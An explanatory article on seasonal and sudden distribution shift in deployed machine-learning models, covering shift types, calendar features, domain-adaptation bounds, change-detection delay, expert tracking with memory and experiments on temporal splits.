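# Seasonal and sudden distribution shift in deployed machine-learning systems

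## Distribution shift, and what makes it seasonal or sudden

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. It is common because shopping habits, diseases, laws and weather keep changing after the training data is collected. Some of these changes return every year on known dates. Others, such as a pandemic, a blackout or a war, come without warning and resemble nothing in the training data. People often contrast the two as "seasonal" and "sudden" shift. The contrast is useful but a little misleading, because "seasonal" refers to when a shift recurs, while "sudden" refers to how fast it happens.

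### Training and deployment

Engineers train this kind of model on past pairs of an input X and a correct answer Y. In a hospital, X might be a chest X-ray and Y a doctor's diagnosis. At a power company, X might be the hour and the temperature, and Y the demand for electricity. Training adjusts the model to fit these pairs as closely as possible, which produces an estimate of P(Y|X), the probability of each answer given the input. Engineers then deploy the model, using that estimate on new inputs whose answers nobody has yet.

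A model fitted to past data works on future data only if both come from the same joint distribution P(X, Y), as Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) explain in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*. Training minimises the average error on n past examples, the "empirical risk" (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f is the model and L is a penalty for wrong outputs. The user cares about the "true risk" E[L(f(X), Y)], the expected penalty over future cases. If the distribution stays the same, the empirical risk approaches the true risk as n grows. If it changes, a low error on the training data doesn't guarantee a low error in use. Tamang and colleagues give the example of models that predict electricity demand from past usage, temperature and humidity, and that fail as the climate changes and renewable energy spreads.

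### Covariate, label and concept shift

Distribution shift means that P(X, Y) ≠ Q(X, Y), where P is the distribution behind the training data and Q is the distribution behind the data in deployment. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) give this definition under the name "dataset shift" in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, and list six other names that researchers had used for the same idea. The joint distribution factors in two ways, P(X, Y) = P(Y|X)P(X) = P(X|Y)P(Y), and the standard types of shift differ in which factor changes.

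In covariate shift, the inputs (covariates) change in frequency or kind, but the relation between input and correct answer stays the same: P(X) ≠ Q(X), but P(Y|X) = Q(Y|X). *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) describes a business that makes predictions about its customers from socio-economic factors while the make-up of its customer base changes over the years. If young renters become more common but behave as they always did, an estimate that was accurate for them stays accurate. Errors increase when the training data had few young renters, because a crude estimate for them now affects a large share of the predictions.

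In label shift, the correct answers change in frequency while the typical inputs for each answer stay the same: P(Y) ≠ Q(Y), but P(X|Y) = Q(X|Y). Seasonal illness is the usual example. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a hospital that trains a pneumonia model in August, using X-rays from a group of patients in which 0.1% had pneumonia. In January the same model flags 5% of patients. The true share is probably higher, because a model trained at the low rate will underestimate pneumonia in ambiguous cases.

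A change in the rate of pneumonia can change the correct reading of an X-ray, even if the disease looks the same on the X-ray. Suppose that a shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of patients with pneumonia and 2% of patients without it. At the August rate, a patient with the shadow has pneumonia with probability 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.01998), or about 4%. At a rate of 5%, that probability rises to about 68%.

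Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and correct answer, written P(Y|X) ≠ Q(Y|X), even if the inputs look the same as before. Webb and colleagues give the example of tax law. A tax return that complied with the rules last year may break them this year, even with the same figures. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* adds fashion, job titles and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call concept shift the hardest of the three types. Some of the old examples now have wrong answers, so giving more weight to the most relevant ones no longer repairs the model.

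As the pneumonia arithmetic shows, label shift changes P(Y|X) too, so the formula for concept shift doesn't exclude it. Moreno-Torres and colleagues separate the two by asking what causes what. Where the answer causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, a change in P(Y) alone is label shift, and a change in the symptoms of the disease is concept shift. Webb and colleagues doubt that this works in general, because in many real tasks some inputs cause the answer, others result from it, and others merely share a cause with it. For practical purposes, the difference is that the old examples, suitably reweighted, can still be used to train a model for the new conditions under label shift but not under concept shift.

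Reweighting only works within the support of the training data, meaning the range of situations the data cover. Lipton and colleagues can correct for a new pneumonia rate without any new diagnoses, but only if every diagnosis that occurs in use also occurred in training, because there are no examples to reweight for a disease missing from the training data. They also point out that correction is impossible if the training and deployment distributions can differ in arbitrary ways.

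Several things may also change together. A lockdown, for example, changes both who orders from a shop and what a given customer wants in the same week. Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention this case only briefly, partly because they think it is rarer than the others and partly because they considered it impossible to solve. The second reason seems sounder than the first.

### How fast, and how foreseeable

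These formulas don't describe when or how quickly a shift happens. A seasonal shift recurs at known times and has appeared in earlier cycles. A sudden shift happens in a short time relative to the interval between model updates. A shift that isn't seasonal is therefore new or unscheduled, and one that isn't sudden is slow.

Speed is the simpler property to define. Lecture slides titled *Ensemble Approaches for Data Stream Mining* define it as the inverse of the time the new distribution takes to replace the old one. Webb and colleagues call a change abrupt when S − E ≤ δ, where E is the time one stable period ends, S is the time the next begins, and δ depends on the application. They contrast a market crash, which changes share prices almost at once, with a recession, which changes them over a long period. For a deployed model, the natural δ is the interval between updates. If engineers retrain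 a model every month, a week-long crash falls between two updates, while a recession spans many.

Webb and colleagues note that when a shift starts, when it ends and what changes can each be predictable or not. For a trained model, the most important things are knowing when the shift will come and having earlier examples of it in the data. A shift can be fast or slow, and foreseeable or not, which gives four combinations.

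| | Foreseeable | Unforeseen |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | Holiday sales peak | Lockdown |
| **Slow** | Turn of the seasons | Slow change of taste |

The holiday peak is a very abrupt shift. Webb and colleagues give the example of Cyber Monday, the Monday after Thanksgiving in the United States, when online shops offer large one-day discounts and their sales figures look unlike those of most other days. The start of the flu season is similar, though its timing is less exact. *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) describes a sudden surge of pneumonia cases whose symptoms stay much the same. City weather shifts more slowly, changing gradually from season to season and repeating each year, though winter can begin earlier in some years than in others.

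A lockdown changes a shop's sales as quickly as Cyber Monday does, but it is a surprise event, meaning that nobody knew its timing in advance and its effects are missing or nearly missing from the training data. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Žliobaitė, 2010) illustrates a slow change of taste with Kate, a newspaper reader who reads more and more about real estate as her interest in buying a flat grows. A recommendation system could not have predicted this change from the calendar.

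Comparisons of seasonal and sudden shift usually set the turn of the seasons against a lockdown. These sit in diagonally opposite cells of the table, so they differ in both speed and foreseeability. If a model copes with autumn and fails in a lockdown, the comparison can't show which difference was responsible. The other two cells help separate them. Cyber Monday, for example, is very fast, yet a shop with five years of records has five examples of it and knows the date of the next. Foreseeability and earlier examples evidently matter more than speed. Speed matters mainly when the shift is unforeseen, because it determines how much error accumulates before anyone can update the model.

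Knowing when a shift will happen is also separate from having examples of it. A new tax law may have a published starting date but no examples. Where dengue, a viral infection spread by mosquitoes, is common, clinics have records of earlier outbreaks but don't know when the next will come. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (Evans and G'Sell, 2020) notes that the prevalence of dengue changes quickly through both seasonal trends and outbreaks. Both changes are the same label shift mathematically, but only the seasonal one follows the calendar.

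The research literature often blurs these distinctions. *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021) notes that a recurring change, such as a seasonal one, can be sudden or gradual, but *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) still lists "recurrent" beside "sudden" and "gradual" as though all three were speeds. Terminology is also inconsistent. The table of synonyms in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists "concept shift" as a term for both a change in P(Y|X) and any sudden change.

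Researchers also disagree about whether predictability is a property of the shift itself. Minku, White and Yao, in *The Impact of Diversity on On-line Ensemble Learning*, included it among several separate criteria for sorting shifts. Žliobaitė objected that predictability belongs to the designer's assumptions about the future, not to the change. She excludes strictly periodic seasonality from "concept drift", the data-stream field's name for distribution shift over time, but includes seasonality whose timing is uncertain, such as a summer peak in ice-cream sales that starts at a different time each year. Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, define drift as unforeseeable, so hotter summers and cooler winters are "not drift, just part of the concept".

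This is partly a choice of words, but Žliobaitė's point about the designer seems right. Winter is a shift for a model trained only on summer data. If the training data covers several full years, P(X, Y) already includes winter, and an input for the time of year can indicate which part of the distribution applies.

### Three senses of "easier"

Calling seasonal shift "easier" than unexpected shift can mean that the model's error rises less when the shift arrives, that its accuracy recovers sooner, or that the operators had warning and acted beforehand.

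A model's error when a shift arrives depends on how far the new data lie from the old and whether the training data covered the new situation. To recover, someone or something has to notice the shift, correct answers have to come in, and engineers have to retrain the model or hand its decisions to a fallback, such as a simpler rule or a person. Evans and G'Sell measure the first step by the detection delay, T − ν, where ν is the time the data change and T is the time the alarm goes off. An alarm before ν is a false alarm. A more sensitive alarm shortens the delay but produces more false alarms, so the best setting depends on how much harm each does. The later steps can take longer than the first, especially with delayed labels, where the correct answers become known only some time after the predictions.

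Under a slow shift, a system may do well in the first sense and badly in the second. Žliobaitė observes that when each step of a change is very small, the change shows only over a longer period, and the first examples of a new pattern are easy to mistake for noise. Kate's recommendations get a little worse each month without setting off an alarm. When a shift is very short, recovery can even do harm. Webb and colleagues warn that a system that adapts to a one-day event may lose accuracy afterwards, unless it detects that the event has passed and restores the old model.

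Advance warning of shift has received less attention than detection. Žliobaitė notes that most methods assume, usually implicitly, that the near future will resemble the recent past. Li, Yang and colleagues (2022) point out in *DDG-DA* that a model adapted to the latest data is always one step behind if the data keeps changing. Their method instead forecasts the next period's distribution and resamples past examples to match the forecast, so that the model adapts before the change. They tested it on stock prices, electricity load and solar irradiance, and reported improvements on all three. They also plotted how the data in these tasks changed over time, and concluded that drastic unexpected changes happen only occasionally.

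That conclusion may not hold for deployed systems in general. Electricity load and sunshine depend on the time of day and year more closely than most things do, and Read and Žliobaitė describe the literature on which kinds of shift occur in practice as very limited. The method also builds its forecast from past examples, so it can anticipate a new mixture of familiar conditions but not conditions it has never seen.

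### Kinds of evidence

Theory can establish what follows from stated assumptions, such as which shifts an extra input could compensate for, but not how often those assumptions hold. Experiments get closer to that. A researcher can train two versions of a model that differ in one input, or withhold an event from the training data and measure the model's error when the event occurs. Either test isolates a cause fairly well. The weakness is that the researcher picks the event from an archive and so already knows about it.

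Records of systems running in 2020 document real surprise and real losses, but too much changed at once to tell which change did the damage, and there is no comparable period without the pandemic. Surveys and case reports from operators describe how people noticed a shift and what they did about it, which error rates don't show. However, they lean towards failures that somebody noticed and was willing to describe. Military studies cover settings in which a wrong output can kill people and an opponent may cause the shift on purpose. Armed forces keep much of their operational data secret, so published results are better at showing that a failure is possible than at showing how often it happens.

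## Why a time-of-year attribute can absorb a seasonal shift but not a surprise

A time attribute is a model input that encodes the hour, weekday, month, holiday or position in the year. It lets a model learn a separate answer for each season if the training data contain examples of every season. The training data contain no examples of a surprise event, and no choice of inputs can make up for that.

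### Averaging over the seasons

Let S be the season. For any input x, the probability of an answer y is an average over the seasons in which x occurs:

P(y|x) = Σₛ P(y|x, s) P(s|x)

The weight P(s|x) is the share of cases with input x that fall in season s. A model that doesn't have S as an input can only estimate P(y|x), so it learns an average of the terms P(y|x, s) with the weights of the training period. But on any given day only one season applies, so its weight is 1 and the others are 0. The learned average is then wrong, even though none of the terms P(y|x, s) has changed.

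Suppose daily demand for a product is 100 units in summer and 40 in winter, and half the training days fall in each season. A model that minimises squared error without the season as an input predicts the mean, 70, and is off by 30 every day. With the season as an input, it predicts 100 in summer and 40 in winter, with no error.

A change of season is a concept shift for a model that doesn't take the season as an input, because the same input x now has a different correct answer y. Adding the season, s, as an input makes the change only a covariate shift, because P(y|x, s) stays fixed and only the frequency of each value of s changes. For example, a pneumonia model with the month as an input could learn that a shadow on an X-ray is more likely to mean pneumonia in January than in August, if its training data included X-rays from both times of year.

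A time-of-year attribute adds less when the other inputs already indicate the season. If a model of electricity demand receives the outdoor temperature, a reading of −10 °C makes winter almost certain, so the month adds little. The month adds more at 15 °C, because such a day could be in April or October, and people may use electricity differently in those two months. The gain therefore has to be measured for each task.

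### Encoding the calendar

The simplest encoding is a set of twelve month indicators, each equal to 1 in its own month and 0 otherwise. These let the model fit any pattern across the year, but the prediction jumps at the end of each month, and each month's estimate uses only that month's data. They also hide short peaks. If demand is 400 on a November holiday and 100 on the other 29 days, the November average is 110, which is wrong on all 30 days. Adding a holiday flag, which is 1 on the holiday and 0 otherwise, lets the model treat that day separately.

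A plain day number from 1 to 365 has a different problem. It puts 31 December and 1 January 364 steps apart, although conditions on the two days are usually similar. Engineers avoid this with a pair of inputs,

sin(2πt/365.25) and cos(2πt/365.25),

where t counts days from a fixed starting date and the extra quarter-day allows for leap years. The pair places each date on a circle of radius 1. The distance between 31 December and 1 January is then about 0.017, while two dates half a year apart are 2 apart. The model needs both inputs, because each one alone confuses pairs of dates. If t = 1 on 1 January, the sine is the same on 30 January and around 2 June, but the cosine is positive on one date and negative on the other.

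In a linear model, one sine and cosine pair with a one-year period can only produce a single smooth wave, with a peak and a trough half a year apart. Electricity demand often has two peaks a year, one for heating and one for air conditioning. To fit both, engineers can add a second pair with half the period or use a more flexible model, such as a decision tree.

### When the pattern can be learned

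All these encodings need several past cycles. Five years of daily records contain about 1,826 rows but only five Decembers, and the days within one December share the same weather and economy. A model learning what December is like therefore has effectively closer to 5 examples than to 155. With a single year of data, the model can't separate the season from whatever else happened during it. If that year's summer had a heatwave, the model will treat the heatwave as a normal part of summer.

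A past surprise in the training data causes a similar problem. If summer demand was 100 in four years and 10 in a fifth, the season-aware model predicts the average, 82, and is off by 18 in every normal summer that follows.

The pattern, P(y|x, s), also has to stay the same from year to year. If summer demand rises by 3 units a year, the average of the last five summers is 9 units below demand in the next one. Adding the year as an input can correct for a steady trend like this, but not for one that changes direction.

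Finally, the attribute has to match the timing of the event. Easter can fall from 22 March to 25 April, and Ramadan begins about 11 days earlier each year. A day-of-year attribute spreads the effect of Easter over five weeks, whereas a flag set from the actual calendar puts it on the right days. Some seasonal events, such as Žliobaitė's summer peak in ice-cream sales, have no published date. For these the attribute supplies only the usual timing, and the model will be wrong for a week or two when the peak comes early.

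### A surprise in the demand example

Now suppose a surprise event cuts summer demand from 100 to 10. The season-blind model still predicts 70, so its error is 60. The season-aware model predicts 100, so its error is 90. The time-of-year attribute makes the error larger because it moves the prediction toward normal summer demand, which is further from the actual demand.

Whether the time-of-year attribute helps or hurts depends on the direction of the surprise. If summer demand is d, the season-blind model's error is |70 − d| and the season-aware model's is |100 − d|, so the season-aware model does worse only when d is below 85. If the surprise had raised demand to 130, the season-blind model would have been off by 60 and the season-aware one by 30. In general, the attribute does harm when the surprise leaves demand closer to the yearly average than to the seasonal norm.

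The time-of-year attribute is still usually worth having. Let q be the share of all days in the year on which summer demand is cut to 10. The average error is 30 + 30q for the season-blind model and 90q for the season-aware one, so the season-aware model is better unless the surprise lasts all summer. The surprise matters more if large errors do disproportionate harm. With squared error, the averages are 900 + 2,700q and 8,100q, which are equal at q = 1/6. A two-month surprise then cancels the year's gain from the attribute, while a one-day blackout barely reduces it.

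### Events with no precedent

Even a better attribute, such as a flag for lockdowns, can't rule out large errors after a surprise, because two possible worlds can agree on all past data and differ afterwards. For example, demand might fall to 10 tomorrow in one world and rise to 190 in the other. The records up to today are identical, so any model built from them makes the same prediction p in both worlds. Since |p − 10| + |p − 190| is at least 180, the error is at least 90 in one of the two. More records of the same past don't help, because they are also identical in both worlds.

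A lockdown flag runs into this problem directly. Before the first lockdown, the flag is 0 in every row of the training data. If the model is

demand = seasonal average + β × flag,

then every value of β fits the past equally well. Many training methods penalise large coefficients, and these set β to 0, so the prediction doesn't change when an operator switches the flag on. An expert could set β by hand, but that number would come from the expert's judgement and not from the data. After a lockdown has lasted some weeks and the sales figures are in, the model can estimate β, and the flag may be useful in a second lockdown.

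The argument places no limits on what the future can be, and engineers who are willing to assume more can do better. Suppose the model receives the number of people at work each day, and demand depends on this number in the same way during a lockdown as on Sundays and public holidays. A lockdown then resembles a long run of Sundays and lies partly within the support of the training data. I think this is the strongest argument for adding inputs that measure causes instead of dates. But past data can't confirm that the relation will hold in the next emergency.

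### Bounds on error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a general limit on error after a shift, for models that answer yes or no. They call the training distribution the source and the distribution in use the target. For every classifier h in a class H of possible classifiers,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(D_S, D_T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of source and target cases that h gets wrong. The term d measures how much the inputs have changed. Two classifiers in H may disagree at different rates on source and target inputs, and d is twice the largest such difference over all pairs. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H achieves. With finite samples, the bound has a further term that shrinks as the samples grow.

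The demand example fits this if the question is whether demand will exceed 70. A season-blind model with no other inputs, trained in summer and used in winter, gets the same inputs in both seasons, so d = 0. But any rule that is right in summer is wrong in winter, so λ = 1 and the bound allows an error of 100%, which is also the actual error. If the model has the season as an input and a full year of training data, the rule "yes in summer, no in winter" is always right, so λ = 0. The bound still allows an error of 50% in winter, because half the training days were summer days and d = 1. The actual error is 0, so the bound, which is only an upper limit, can be loose.

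A surprise event can raise λ without changing the inputs. During a lockdown, for example, the correct answers may change even though the date and temperature are ordinary. Engineers can estimate d from inputs alone, but to estimate λ they need correct answers from the target. Ben-David and colleagues point out that when λ is large, no classifier does well on both distributions, so training on the source alone can't be expected to produce a good classifier for the target.

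The lecture slides *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) give another bound that suits seasons better. If the relation between input and answer stays the same, and every input is at least C times as common in training as in use, then the target error is at most 1/C times the source error. Winter days make up half of the training data, so C = ½ when the model is used in winter, and its error then is at most twice the yearly average. Cyber Monday is one day in 365, so C = 1/365, and with an average error of 0.1% the bound allows an error of up to 36.5% on that day. For an input that never occurred in training, C = 0 and there is no limit. Ben-David notes that the bound may also become meaningless when even the best available classifier makes some errors on the source.

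More data from before the shift doesn't remove these terms. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a version of the bound in which one term shrinks as the number of source examples grows, while the terms for the change in inputs and the change in answers stay the same size.

Even strong assumptions about the shift don't always make learning reliable. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examines three: source and target inputs are similar, some classifier in H does well on both, and the shift is a pure covariate shift. It proves that if either of the first two fails, the other two assumptions don't guarantee successful learning. This holds for every learning method that has no correct answers from the target, even if it can see the target inputs. The paper also gives pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, where reweighting the source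 examples greatly improves the result in one task and badly damages it in the other. This is another instance of the two-worlds argument, and it qualifies the usual advice to reweight under covariate shift.

Even within the support, a learner can need too many examples. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that, even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In the version on Ben-David's slides, every input is at least half as common in training as in use, and the learner knows a simple class of rules that contains a perfect one for the target. In the worst case, the learner still needs at least √(0.8N) examples to have a 95% chance of getting its error below 5%, where N is the number of possible inputs. That is about 916 examples if each input consists of 20 yes-or-no features,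 and about 938,000 if it consists of 40.

These impossibility results are about the worst case. They prove that there are tasks on which every method fails, but not that lockdowns or blackouts are among them. A real emergency leaves many relations intact, since people still sleep at night and use more heating when it's cold. However, the theorems do rule out a guarantee based only on past data and new inputs.

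Adapting to a shift becomes easier once some labelled examples from the new conditions arrive. Ben-David and colleagues analyse training that minimises α times the error on new examples plus (1 − α) times the error on old ones. This weighted error differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ), where d measures the difference between the old and new data and λ is the lowest combined error that any one model in the class can achieve on both. The larger the shift, the more weight the new examples should get, even though a small number of them gives a noisy estimate of the target error. In a sentiment-classification experiment, an intermediate weighting did better than using only old data, only new data, or equal weights for all examples.

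### The delay before an alarm

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, studied how quickly an alarm can report a shift. He considered all alarm rules with a mean time between false alarms of at least γ, and looked for the one with the shortest delay in the worst case, whenever the change happens and whatever the data looked like before it. For large γ, the shortest possible delay is approximately

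ln(γ) / KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, ∫ f₁(x) ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) dx, where f₀ and f₁ are the distributions before and after the change. It measures how much evidence for the change an average new observation provides. If γ is 1,000 days and KL is 0.5 a day, the delay is ln(1,000)/0.5, or about 14 days.

The formula is easiest to understand from CUSUM, a procedure that reaches this limit. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes how the procedure adds ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) to a running score each day and resets the score to zero if it becomes negative. Before the change, the added amount is negative on average, so the score stays near zero. After the change, the score rises by KL a day on average. The alarm goes off when the score reaches ln(γ), which takes about ln(γ)/KL days. A threshold of ln(γ) is high enough because the probability that the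 score reaches a given height by chance falls exponentially with that height. Raising γ to 10,000 days, which makes false alarms ten times rarer, adds less than five days to the delay.

For normally distributed data, a shift of δ standard deviations gives KL = δ²/2, so a KL of 0.5 corresponds to a shift of one standard deviation. Suppose daily demand varies around its seasonal average with a standard deviation of 10 units, and γ is again 1,000 days.

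| Fall in demand | KL per day | Delay from the formula | Total error before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 0.045 | about 150 days | about 460 units |
| 10 units | 0.5 | about 14 days | about 140 units |
| 90 units | 40.5 | first day | about 90 units |

By this measure, the fall from 100 to 10 does less damage before the alarm than a fall of 3 units that goes unnoticed for months. Knowing what to predict on the second day of a lockdown is usually harder than noticing the lockdown.

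The delay is also counted in observations, so its length in time depends on how often they arrive. Xie and colleagues show a run in which CUSUM needed 60 observations to detect a small change, which would take two months at one observation a day or one second at 60 a second. If the alarm monitors the model's errors and the correct answers arrive a month late, detection takes a month longer.

Although the time attribute made the first error larger, it makes the surprise easier to detect. An alarm that uses summer demand as its baseline all year will go off every autumn, when demand falls from 100 to 40. Monitoring the difference between actual demand and a season-aware prediction instead removes the seasonal change, so a surprise stands out clearly.

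Lorden's result assumes that observations are independent and that both distributions are known. *Change, dependence, and discovery* reviews later work by the statistician T. L. Lai, who extended the theory to dependent data in 1998.

 In Lai's version, as *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) sets out, the score uses the probability of each observation given all the earlier ones.

Knowing f₁ is the bigger problem, because a surprise is by definition a change whose effects nobody has recorded. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) calls the assumption of two known distributions "extremely oversimplified" in practice. Suppose engineers set up CUSUM to detect a fall in demand of one standard deviation. If demand falls by two, the score rises by 1.5 a day instead of the ideal 2, and the alarm takes 4.6 days instead of 3.5. If demand falls by only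 half a standard deviation, the score doesn't rise on average. If demand rises, the score falls, and an alarm becomes less likely than before the change.

*Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) covers the case where engineers know only a range of possible distributions, and gives an upper limit on how much longer the worst-case delay becomes. The range still has to include the one that occurs. Lorden's formula is therefore best read as the delay for a detector whose designers knew in advance what the surprise would look like. Designers of practical detectors don't know this, and their detectors often track a model's error rate instead.

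### What recurrence is worth

If earlier conditions return, a system can go back to a model that worked before. In *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, Bousquet and Warmuth (2002) worked out how much this helps. Each day in their setting, a system combines the forecasts of n predictors, called experts, into a weighted forecast. It then learns the correct answer and reduces the weights of the predictors that did badly. Success is measured by the system's extra loss compared with the best sequence of predictors chosen in hindsight.

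Without memory, each switch to another predictor adds about ln n to the system's loss, because the system has to find the right one among all n. If the best sequence keeps returning to a pool of m predictors, a system with memory incurs a one-time loss to identify the pool, and each return then adds only about ln m. With n = 1,000 and m = 4, each return adds about 1.4 instead of 6.9.

By the end of summer, a predictor that works well in winter has almost no weight left, so how quickly it recovers depends on how much weight the system gives back to it. Fixed-Share, an older method, takes a small fraction α of the total weight each day and divides it equally among all 1,000 predictors, so the winter predictor restarts with about α/1,000. The simplest version of Bousquet and Warmuth's method instead divides that fraction in proportion to each predictor's average past weight. If the winter predictor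 held nearly all the weight on half of the past days, it restarts with about α/2, 500 times as much, and recovers far sooner.

The total saving is less impressive, because the system also has to work out when each switch happens. Robinson and Herbster, in *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory*, compare the guarantees. Over T days with k switches, and with a penalty of −ln(p) when the system gave probability p to what happened, the extra loss under Fixed-Share is at most

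(k + 1) ln n + k ln((T − 1)/k) + k

For Bousquet and Warmuth's best version, the limit is

m ln n + 2k ln((T − 1)/k) + k ln(m − 1) + k + k ln ln(eT)

The term k ln((T − 1)/k) is the cost of locating the switches, and Bousquet and Warmuth's bound includes it twice. Take ten years of daily data with four seasons a year, so that T = 3,650, k = 39 and m = 4, and let n = 1,000. The formulas then give these limits:

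| Method | Limit on extra loss |
|---|---|
| Fixed-Share, no memory | 492 |
| Bousquet and Warmuth | 550 |
| Robinson and Herbster | 485 |
| Theoretical ideal with memory | 282 |
| Calendar known, separate weights for each season | 28 |

In this example, the guarantee for the 2002 method is worse than the one for having no memory at all, and the guarantee for the improved 2021 method is only slightly better. These guarantees are upper limits for the worst case, so the methods may rank differently in practice. Robinson and Herbster cite experiments in which methods with memory did better than methods without it.

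The last row follows from the standard result that finding the best single predictor adds at most ln n to the loss. With a calendar, the system can keep separate weights for each season, so the extra loss is at most 4 ln n, with nothing added for the switches. Knowing when the seasons change, in addition to having seen them before, reduces the figure from 282 to 28. Dengue outbreaks recur without a timetable, so the system can benefit from memory of earlier outbreaks but not from a calendar.

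The theory makes no assumptions about how the data arise, so it holds even if an opponent chooses the outcomes. But it requires the correct answer after every forecast, which systems with delayed labels don't have. The best settings also depend on the number of switches, which Robinson and Herbster acknowledge is usually unknown in practice. The guarantee also only compares the system's performance with that of the available predictors. In the first lockdown, all 1,000 predictors might predict summer demand of around 100, and a system that quickly found the best of them would still be off by about 90.

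## Experiments with time attributes and withheld events

In theory, a time attribute helps a model handle seasonal shifts but not an event missing from its training data. Researchers test such claims by changing one input, or one kind of training example, and comparing the resulting models on the same later data.

### Adding the date as an input

*TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) contains eight large industry datasets in which every row has a timestamp. The tasks include predicting loan defaults, house prices, restaurant cooking times and the temperature. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (Cai and Ye, 2025) used these datasets to test time attributes. Cai and Ye trained three types of neural network without the timestamp, then with the timestamp in four encodings, and scored every version on data from after the training period.

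| Encoding of the timestamp | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| One number that grows with time | −0.05% |
| Year, month, day, hour, minute and second | −0.39% |
| Generic learned encoding of a number | +0.25% |
| Yearly, monthly, weekly and daily waves, with an optional trend | +0.54% |

The last encoding, Cai and Ye's own, extends the sine and cosine pair to four periods, with several waves for each, and combines the waves through a small trainable layer.

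A model can use the month as an input in a new year because month values repeat. Training data from 2021 to 2025 include five Julys but no dates in 2026. A model that uses the raw date therefore has to extrapolate, and the result depends heavily on the type of model. A linear model extends its trend line. A decision tree splits cases at thresholds such as "after 1 November 2025", so it puts every future date in the same group as the last days of training.

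Suppose the records end in winter for the product with a demand of 100 in summer and 40 in winter. A tree that receives only the raw date can fit the past perfectly by splitting the timeline into seasons. It then predicts 40 for the whole of the next year, which is correct in winter but 60 too low in summer. The average absolute error is 30, the same as with no date, but the average squared error is 1,800 instead of 900.

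The six calendar fields did worst in Cai and Ye's comparison, perhaps partly because they include the year, which doesn't repeat. Cai and Ye's own encoding can also include the raw date to capture trends, and they chose whether to include it for each dataset during tuning. Electricity forecasters separate repeating cycles from long-term trends by hand. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (2021) describes a model with one input that climbs from 0 to 1 every year and another that grows steadily over the whole record, so the model has to extrapolate only on the second input.

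The 0.54% gain is small, but each dataset has between 98 and 1,026 other features, some of which probably reveal the season already. The gain was 1.31% for a plain network, 0.30% for a network that looks up similar past cases, and 0.01% for a network that already had a special encoding for numbers. The 1.31% is an average over eight datasets and may come mostly from the loan-default data, where the plain network did little better than guessing, so even a modest improvement is a large percentage.

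Cai and Ye also examined the internal representation of a network trained on insurance data. It separated weekdays from weekends only weakly without the time encoding, but separated the individual days of the week with it. This difference is better evidence for the mechanism than the average score, because it suggests that the network had learned something specific to each phase of the cycle.

### Calendar inputs in electricity forecasts

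Time attributes can help more when a model has few other inputs. *A generalised multi-factor deep learning electricity load forecasting model for wildfire-prone areas* (2023) compared three versions of a neural network that forecasts electricity demand. The first received only past consumption. The second also received one of three labels (weekday, weekend or holiday), and the third received one of eight (a day of the week or holiday). The mean absolute percentage error was 4.23% lower with eight labels than with none, and 1.01% lower than with three. About three-quarters of the gain therefore came from the coarser division into weekdays, weekends and holidays. The labels helped most at peaks in consumption.

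The attributes that matter vary by grid. *Analysis of Weather and Time Features in Machine Learning-aided ERCOT Load Forecasting* (2023) found that on the Texas grid the month was a significant predictor of demand and the day of the week a weak one. In an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to measure its contribution, removing temperature did little harm, apparently because the remaining inputs largely predicted temperature.

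Developers now also train time-series models on large collections of data so that one model can forecast many different series. *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) examined how such a model uses a holiday flag by splitting each forecast into contributions from its inputs. For the 1 May holiday, a Thursday, the flag lowered the forecast. For 2 May it raised the forecast, which kept the model from projecting the previous day's low demand forward.

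The flag didn't always work. On 7 January, the first working day after the Christmas holidays in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, low demand the day before made the forecast too low. This analysis describes how the model used the flag but doesn't measure how much worse the model would have done without it, so it is weaker evidence than an ablation.

*Spatial Weather, Socio-Economic and Political Risks in Probabilistic Load Forecasting* (2024) classifies all calendar effects on demand as deterministic, because an operator can set a holiday flag years ahead. It also treats 18 December to 6 January as a single holiday period, because demand stays low throughout.

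### How a random split hides a shift

Cai and Ye tested their models on later data, but many researchers use a random split. They shuffle all the rows and set some aside for testing, so test cases come from the same days as training cases. With a time-based split, researchers train on the data before a certain date and test on the data after it.

Suppose five years of records include a 60-day summer lockdown that cuts daily demand from 100 to 10. If a random split puts 80% of the rows in the training set, about 48 lockdown days go into training and 12 into testing. A model with a lockdown flag can learn the lower demand from the 48 days and apply it to the 12, so its reported error will be low. If the training data end the day before the lockdown, the same model still predicts 100 and is off by 90 on every lockdown day. The random split measures how well the model fills gaps in a known period,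 but a deployed model has to predict days that come after its training data.

Events are harder to withhold from a general-purpose model. Its training data may already contain the test period, or other series from the same months, such as another country's electricity demand during the same lockdown. Splitting one series by date doesn't withhold an event that appears elsewhere in the training data.

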